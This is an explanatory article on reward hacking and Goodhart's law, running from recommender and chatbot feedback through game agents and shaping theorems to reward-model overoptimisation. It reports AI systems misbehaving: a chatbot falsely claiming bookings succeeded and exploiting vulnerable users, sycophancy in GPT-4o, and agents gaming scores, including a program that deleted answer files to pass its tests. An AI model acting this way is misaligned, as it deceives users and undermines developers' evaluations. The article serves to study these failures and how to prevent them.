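The researchers tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference in therapy chats, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking chats, it stopped the false claims that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by questioning whether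 the weather was good enough.

These results come from simulations that Williams and colleagues designed to reward harmful answers. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, and in the main version of the therapy test, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible. The model still learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't imply this, and larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The simulations don't establish how often a commercial chatbot would meet such users or learn to exploit them, but they do show that a developer cannot rule out such exploitation by checking average scores.

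### Asking people whether they are satisfied

An alternative to counting reactions is to ask people what they think of the service, which platforms already do with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using the answers in ranking can help keep users. The main practical problem is that people answer few surveys but click constantly, so clicks still dominate.

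Surveys are most useful when people click on things they don't really want, as with Twitter's political posts. They help less when people want something that is bad for them or can't tell what they've been given. Thumbs-up ratings are already a kind of satisfaction survey, and they contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A simulated user who believed the false booking was real would have reported being satisfied.

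A user's answer can depend on when the question is asked. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking again on the day of the flight would expose the missing ticket, but asking later might not help someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot and is still pleased with it after a year.

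Satisfaction also leaves out effects on other people. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding reliable news to people's feeds reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened their reported experience by 0.068. A platform that maximised satisfaction would have rejected this change. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization by almost as much, 0.042, without a significant drop in reported experience. A platform could find rankings like this one by setting a minimum level of satisfaction and choosing among the options that meet it.

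## Game and simulation agents paid per event

Designers can usually check easily whether a game-playing agent did what they wanted, because it either scored or didn't. Such agents have still earned high rewards while failing at the game, often because the designer rewarded a small event that they could repeat. These agents take little compute to retrain and are simple to describe mathematically, so researchers have measured how often this happens and proved theorems about when it can.

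### Adding up future rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts in steps and receives a reward after each one. Its objective is usually the *discounted return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.61 when it is 50 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the agent acts forever. A reward of r at every step then adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 100r when γ is 0.99.

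Suppose a designer trains a simulated soccer player to score by giving it a reward of 1 for a goal, which ends the game. An untrained player almost never scores by chance, so the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for each touch of the ball to get it started. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a player that touches the ball at every step forever gets a return of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while a goal adds at most 1, and less if it comes later. Even 23 touches in a row are worth more than an immediate goal, so a player that maximises its return keeps touching the ball and never scores.

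The designer could make the player more short-sighted by lowering the discount factor to 0.9. Endless touching would then be worth only 0.5, which is less than a goal six steps away (0.53) but more than a goal seven steps away (0.48), so the player would still ignore most chances to score. The designer could instead shrink the bonus. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus would have to be less than about 0.0037 before a goal 100 steps away was worth more than touching the ball forever, and a bonus that small might not teach the player much.

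### Three agents that never finished

These rewards are invented, but the soccer player resembles a real one from the 1990s. Its trainers reportedly rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. People usually tell the story second-hand and without figures.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Learning both at once was hard, so they also rewarded the agent for making progress towards the goal. It learned to ride in a loop, because it earned a reward whenever it approached the goal, and moving away didn't cancel that reward. If each metre of progress earned 0.01 and each lap included 20 metres of progress, the agent would gain 0.2 per lap and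 end up where it started.

The most famous case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course and progress around it isn't directly rewarded. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing because it assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent instead drove in a large circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

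The CoastRunners agent is an example of causal Goodhart. Human players are mostly trying to finish the race, and they hit targets on the way, so among them a high score is a sign of good racing. The agent raised the score directly, without racing.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate people, letting people rate the agents' attempts, or having agents infer the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games. A human rater would probably have noticed the circling at once. OpenAI pointed out a weakness in the third idea. An agent that has learned from games with only a small penalty for driving off the road might assume the penalty is also small in settings where leaving the road matters much more.

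### Evolved programs that maximised a count

Agents can exploit a total without learning from rewards step by step. In *digital evolution*, a computer keeps a population of candidate programs or designs, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. In Polyworld the only test was survival, but engineers usually write a *fitness function* to score each candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories of the results.

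GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scored each candidate program by the number of tests it passed. Researchers gave it a sorting program with a bug, along with tests that checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the numbers from the input, a requirement any human programmer would have taken for granted.

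Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so used none. In each case the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. Coding models trained on tests have since found similar shortcuts.

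A team at the University of Freiburg evolved agents to score points in the Atari game Q\*bert. One agent learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but, because of a bug, didn't take away a life, so the agent repeated the trick until the time limit. Another agent found a way to complete the first level that left the platforms blinking while its score kept rising. It reached nearly a million points, when the previous record was around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it restarted from zero many times.

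Lehman and colleagues class GenProg as a case of misspecified fitness and Q\*bert as a case of finding a bug. The difference depends on what the designers wanted. The Q\*bert agent succeeded if they wanted the most points by any means, but the point total was a bad proxy for playing the game well.

The collection shows that many kinds of total can fail as objectives, but not how often they do. Its organisers asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, so experiments that worked as planned were unlikely to appear.

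### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

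F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains roughly the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and loses about the same amount when it moves back. Suppose that a bicycle agent can ride around three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 5 and 8, and that the discount factor is 0.9. One lap from A earns the following bonuses.

| Move | Bonus | Discount | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
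| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0.81 | −6.48 |
| Total | | | 0 |

If the designer paid for the first two moves and charged nothing for the third, every lap would make a profit.

The same cancellation happens on any route. The bonus for the first move includes +γΦ(s₁), and the discounted bonus for the second includes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential except the first cancels, so over an endless run the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. From B, for example, the total is −5 whether the agent circles forever or goes to C and stays there. Because the bonuses change the return of every strategy by the same amount, they don't change which strategy is best.

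The soccer designer could use this by giving a potential of 0.05 to states in which the player is touching the ball and 0 to all others. At a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the ball then adds 0.0495 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 0.05, which is also worth 0.0495 after discounting, so tapping the ball repeatedly earns nothing. If the game can end, the designer also has to give every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise the last potential doesn't cancel, and the agent may prefer one ending to another because of the bonus.

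Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the environment and adds a bonus of any other form risks changing which strategy is best. Some other bonuses are harmless in particular games, but showing this requires further assumptions about the game.

### What shaping cannot repair

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best strategy under the original reward, so it doesn't help if that reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy from racing to going in circles. But in OpenAI's account, the score came from hitting the targets, so they were already part of the original reward. Adding a potential based on distance around the course would have left circling as the best strategy. The designer would have had to reward finishing the race and use the targets only to set potentials.

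The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best strategy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the potentials act like a first guess. Many agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return to expect from each action in each state. An agent that receives the bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potentials can therefore speed up learning or slow it down a lot, depending on how good the guess is.

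Useful advice can also be difficult to express as a potential. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

Ng and colleagues start from a correct reward and ask which changes are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare any proxy with a *true reward*, meaning a reward function that fully captures the target. They call an agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, its *policy*. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J is the expected return, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

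J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true return. The proxy may still give two policies the same score when one has a higher true return.

The example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Policies ranked in opposite orders |
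|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

At most one room can safely be left out here. Differences between rooms can safely be ignored when they are small, but not when the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

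Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy in the first row can be higher for a worse policy. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has an expected proxy of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time has a proxy of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4.

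Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because the expected return is a sum, in which each action in each state contributes its reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take it. Random policies let the agent adjust these numbers by tiny amounts in any direction the environment allows. Except in those two cases, some small adjustment raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

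The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies.

With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The pair must tie before it swaps places, and the reward function at the first such tie treats some policies as equal that the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result. If the policies differ only in how much they do of one thing, every reward function ranks them from least to most, from most to least, or all equal. No proxy can then tie some policies and still rank others, so the theorem has to exclude this case.

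Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes much less about the environment than the theorems about the model feed, and also concludes much less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the goods compete for resources, and showed where maximising a proxy leads. Skalse and colleagues show only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never come near either. Their definition counts even policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

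### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often training on a hackable proxy does harm. They generated small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and worlds with random connections between states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true reward, then trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure.

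The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Falls were more common when the proxy was further from the true reward. They were also slightly larger in agents with a higher discount factor, which fits the soccer example, although the correlation was only about 0.07. The number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3% figure describes these environments and shouldn't be read as the risk for a real project. The rewards were random, whereas designers choose their proxies for a reason and tend to fix those that fail early. On the other hand, these environments were too small for an agent to discover anything as elaborate as the boat's strategy in the lagoon.

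### Following the proxy into a wall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. They represent a reward function as an arrow, and a policy's expected return depends only on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction.

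A cleaning robot with two tasks gives a simplified example. Its battery provides 8 units of energy a day. Cleaning the attic uses 2 units and cleaning the bedroom uses 1. The owner values every cleaning equally, but the proxy counts only attic cleanings. The robot starts by cleaning the bedroom four times a day.

| Attic | Bedroom | Battery used | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
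| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

At first the robot can raise the proxy by adding attic cleanings without changing the number of bedroom cleanings. In the second row it uses the whole battery, so it can raise the proxy further only by giving up two bedroom cleanings for each extra one in the attic. The true reward falls from there on. The model feed peaked for the same reason, when its spare attention ran out.

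In a larger environment the path meets many walls and may turn at each one. The true reward may not fall at the first turn, or at all. But the proxy rises more and more slowly with distance, so the path points further and further from the proxy's arrow, and a turn against the true reward becomes more likely. Greater optimisation pressure is therefore riskier. A proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the true reward is safer, because the path has to turn further before the true reward falls.

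Potential-based shaping is harmless in this picture because its bonuses form an arrow at right angles to the space that contains the solid, so they don't change how policies rank. A plain bonus for touching the ball can change that ranking, because it tilts the reward arrow within that space.

### Stopping before the fall

If the designer knows roughly how far apart the two arrows are, the geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle there might be between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

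(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

where the arrow's length is measured within the space of possible policies. For the cleaning robot that length is 1 and the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.71. On the first stretch the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance, and the robot continues. Along the wall it rises by only 0.45, so training stops at two attic and four bedroom cleanings, where the true reward peaks on this path.

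Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within the angle θ of the proxy can have fallen by the stopping point. If the gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, as they do when training always takes the steepest route, the rule also stops at the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. The rule needs only the angle and the proxy, so it doesn't require someone to keep watching the target, as Neth's proposal to stop when the target starts to fall does. This is useful when harm takes months to appear.

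Because the rule is designed to guard against every possible true reward within the angle, it can stop the agent when continuing would have increased the actual one. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has a baby asleep in the bedroom and wants as few cleanings there as possible, so the true reward is attic cleanings minus bedroom cleanings. This reward's arrow is also 45 degrees from the proxy. Stopping at the wall gives a true reward of 2 − 4 = −2, while continuing to the end would have given 4.

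In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The figures below are for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
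| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In the random worlds, stopping early usually made almost no difference, but a minority of runs had large losses, which raised the average loss. Near the cliff, even a typical run lost nearly half. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential. Since only about a fifth of the runs would have fallen, a designer who can tolerate a bad outcome may do better on average by training to the end.

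The designer also has to choose θ. Too small a value removes the guarantee, while too large a value only makes training stop sooner. The designer could estimate θ from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. Measuring the distance between policies is also resource-intensive, because it requires knowing how often each policy takes every action in every state.

Another version of the method can recover some of the loss. Training pauses when the stopping rule applies, someone supplies a proxy closer to the true reward, and training continues. If the proxies get arbitrarily close to the true reward, this process ends at the best policy. Like the model feed's changing proxies, it depends on someone who can keep supplying better information about the target.

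### Comparing with what came before

More recent work has looked for a definition of hacking that is less strict than Skalse's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025, compare the trained agent with a *reference policy*, such as the way the system behaved before. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, which excludes proxies that nobody would sensibly choose. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

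J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

This definition is close to Neth's actual proxy loss, which also compares the result with the starting point. It excludes pairs of policies that training would never produce, but also some losses that Karwowski and colleagues would count. The cleaning robot's true reward rises from 4 to 6 and then returns to 4, so no hacking has occurred under this definition because the robot ends no worse than it started.

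The weaker definition makes positive guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that an agent maximising the corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues had shown that almost no proxy meets their stricter standard when the agent can use any policy.

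### Correct rewards in a faulty world

An agent can also fail when its reward is right but its simulated world is inaccurate. In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, simulated creatures evolved to swim by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator approximated motion in small time steps, and its errors built up during fast movements. These errors added energy that pushed the creatures along at impossible speeds. Fast swimming was the aim, but the creatures could not have swum that way in real water.

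*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse's definition to such cases. A *world model* predicts what will happen after each action, and many agents now train partly or entirely inside one. The model is *exploitable* if one policy earns more reward than another in the model but less in the real world, under the same reward function. When the agent can use any policy, every inaccurate model is exploitable unless it still ranks all policies correctly, or all policies earn equal reward in the model or in the real world. The proof also covers rewards, so Skalse's theorem is a special case. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe alternative exists in Skalse's setting, but not for world models.

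*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore asks when the disagreements must be small. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single action, and let ε be the largest disagreement the designer will accept. No two policies can then differ by more than ε in one direction in the model and by more than ε in the other direction in reality, provided that

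1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it plans. If the designer accepts disagreements of up to 1 and the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 1%, the right side is 11, so the guarantee covers discount factors up to about 0.91. The soccer player's discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100, and the same guarantee would require probabilities that are wrong by at most about 0.01%. The formula covers the worst case, so a less accurate model may still work for a particular game.

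## Language models trained on a learned approval score

Unlike a game designer, a chatbot developer cannot write down a rule for scoring answers to every question a user might ask. Developers therefore have people compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Rewarding approval already causes problems, such as the flattery OpenAI found in GPT-4o. The reward model adds another source of error, because it would predict some choices wrongly even if people always chose the answer the developer wanted.

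### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so researchers can shift all the scores by the same amount to give the original chatbot an average of zero.

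The simplest way to use the score is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, making high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved from the starting model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the new policy gives it with probability π(y), then

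KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum covers every possible answer. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37. For best-of-n sampling the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for two answers and 3.6 for a hundred.

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. They do this to keep the model writing the kind of answers that raters compared, because the reward model is most reliable on those answers.

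### The 2022 experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires judging a very large number of answers, and paying people to do this would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

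One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and out of 30,000 answers the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

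The averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R was close to

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. A higher α means a faster early gain, and a higher β means the gain runs out sooner.

The best-of-n curve expands to αd − βd², so its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The score falls back to the starting model's average at d = α/β, twice as far out. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at d = 2.5.

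| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from ten answers achieves 72% of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so in this example best-of-n sampling can use many more answers than is optimal and still keep some of the gain.

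The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a height of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is about 1.8, at d = 4.5, and the gain falls to zero at d = 12.2. A long training run can reach that value of d, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They admit that the other formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

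Larger reward models had a lower β, so the language model could optimise against them for longer. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so an amount that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

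The experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier project that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the raters rewarded it. A gold model standing in for those raters would also have given the false grasp a high score.

### Later results on data and length

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

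√min(log M, K)

Training can be compared to picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of N draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average when N is large, so each further gain takes many more draws. The comparisons carry information about only a limited number of answers, so once K exceeds log M, the developer is selecting more finely than the data can support.

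The rule implies that data has sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule also implies that developers should increase the KL budget in line with log M as they collect more data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score fitted √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They have not tested the rule with human raters or by retraining a language model.

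One known error in reward models is scoring answers higher for having more words. Suppose a reward model estimates the value of an answer's content, then adds half a point per hundred words. A direct answer of 100 words with content worth 2 points scores 2.5, while a padded answer of 500 words with content worth 1.5 points scores 4.

Gao and colleagues give two explanations of how a reward model could learn to favour longer answers. Longer answers may have been better within the range of lengths that raters saw, in which case very long answers are an extremal failure. Alternatively, informative answers may be both longer and better, in which case padding is a causal failure, because it adds words without information. In other experiments they ran, optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

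*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the obvious fix, subtracting the effect of length, on methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length. Length is probably just the most noticeable of many flawed features, and training can still exploit the others after it is removed.

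### Ordinary and extreme errors

Gao's curves describe how far the gold score fell but not why some errors do so much more damage than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They show that the outcome of selecting for a high M depends on the *tails* of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

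Suppose half of a model's answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). In the light-tailed case, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³. The developer keeps only answers that score above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Share of good answers, light-tailed error | Share of good answers, heavy-tailed error |
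|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 58% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 51% |

To score above 10, a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad answer needs an error above 10. With the normal error, a good answer is about 15,000 times as likely as a bad one to score that high. With the heavy-tailed error, the chances are 1/729 and 1/1,000, so a good answer is only about 1.4 times as likely to do so.

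El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same rise and fall occurs when G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has a power-law tail like the one in the table. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because selecting harder eventually lowers the goal. An exponential error gives an intermediate result, in which the goal stops improving but doesn't fall.

If errors follow a power law and the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, then by their rough estimate it may be counterproductive to keep less than about the top half of the candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal. In another of their examples, the goal also had a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's, and problems began only when selecting about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy remains a good guide even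 among the highest-scoring candidates.

Feedback between a system and its users might produce heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. The proxy underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 versions of the recommender. The version that did best on the proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this result as suggestive, not as proof that real recommenders behave this way.

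These theorems mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. Goodhart's law stays benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Their heavy-tailed example is much worse, because large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. As selection increases, the goal falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. For a proxy score of 10 or more, their formula gives an expected goal of about 1/100 with one heavy tail and 1/10,000 with a lighter one. To judge the danger, a developer therefore needs to know which answers the large errors affect, as well as how heavy the tail is.

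### What a KL penalty prevents

In Gao's experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. For any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early can still help a lot. *Correlated Proxies* reports an experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting language model had a true score of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a KL penalty lowered that score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

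*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not always prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the learned score. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, even though their answers are no better than the starting model's.

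For example, with the heavy-tailed error from the table, the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Suppose a new policy does so 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Such errors average 1,500, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

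This trick fails when the error is normally distributed, because errors of 1,000 standard deviations are so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normal, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible string, so a more powerful method might still find one with an extreme score.

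This makes Gao's result harder to explain, because light-tailed, independent errors should not have caused a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality, and that answers with large errors tended to be bad. Even unbiased, light-tailed errors can make selection fail if they are concentrated among mediocre answers. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only answers within one standard deviation of average have errors, which have a standard deviation of 2. These middling answers will then get nearly all the highest scores, however many candidates the developer considers.

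The theorem also does not show that real training would find the dangerous policies, since they are only one way of earning a high reward. Capping the reward would rule them out, but a cap can be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. For example, an agent that trades shares should not treat a ruinous loss like a moderate one.

### Penalising rare answers more heavily

The KL penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. *Correlated Proxies* recommends the *chi-squared divergence* instead:

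χ² = Σ π(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)

The χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. It is about 100,000 for the policy that produces errors above 1,000, and about 100 million for the policy that produces errors above a million, even though the second policy has a smaller KL divergence.

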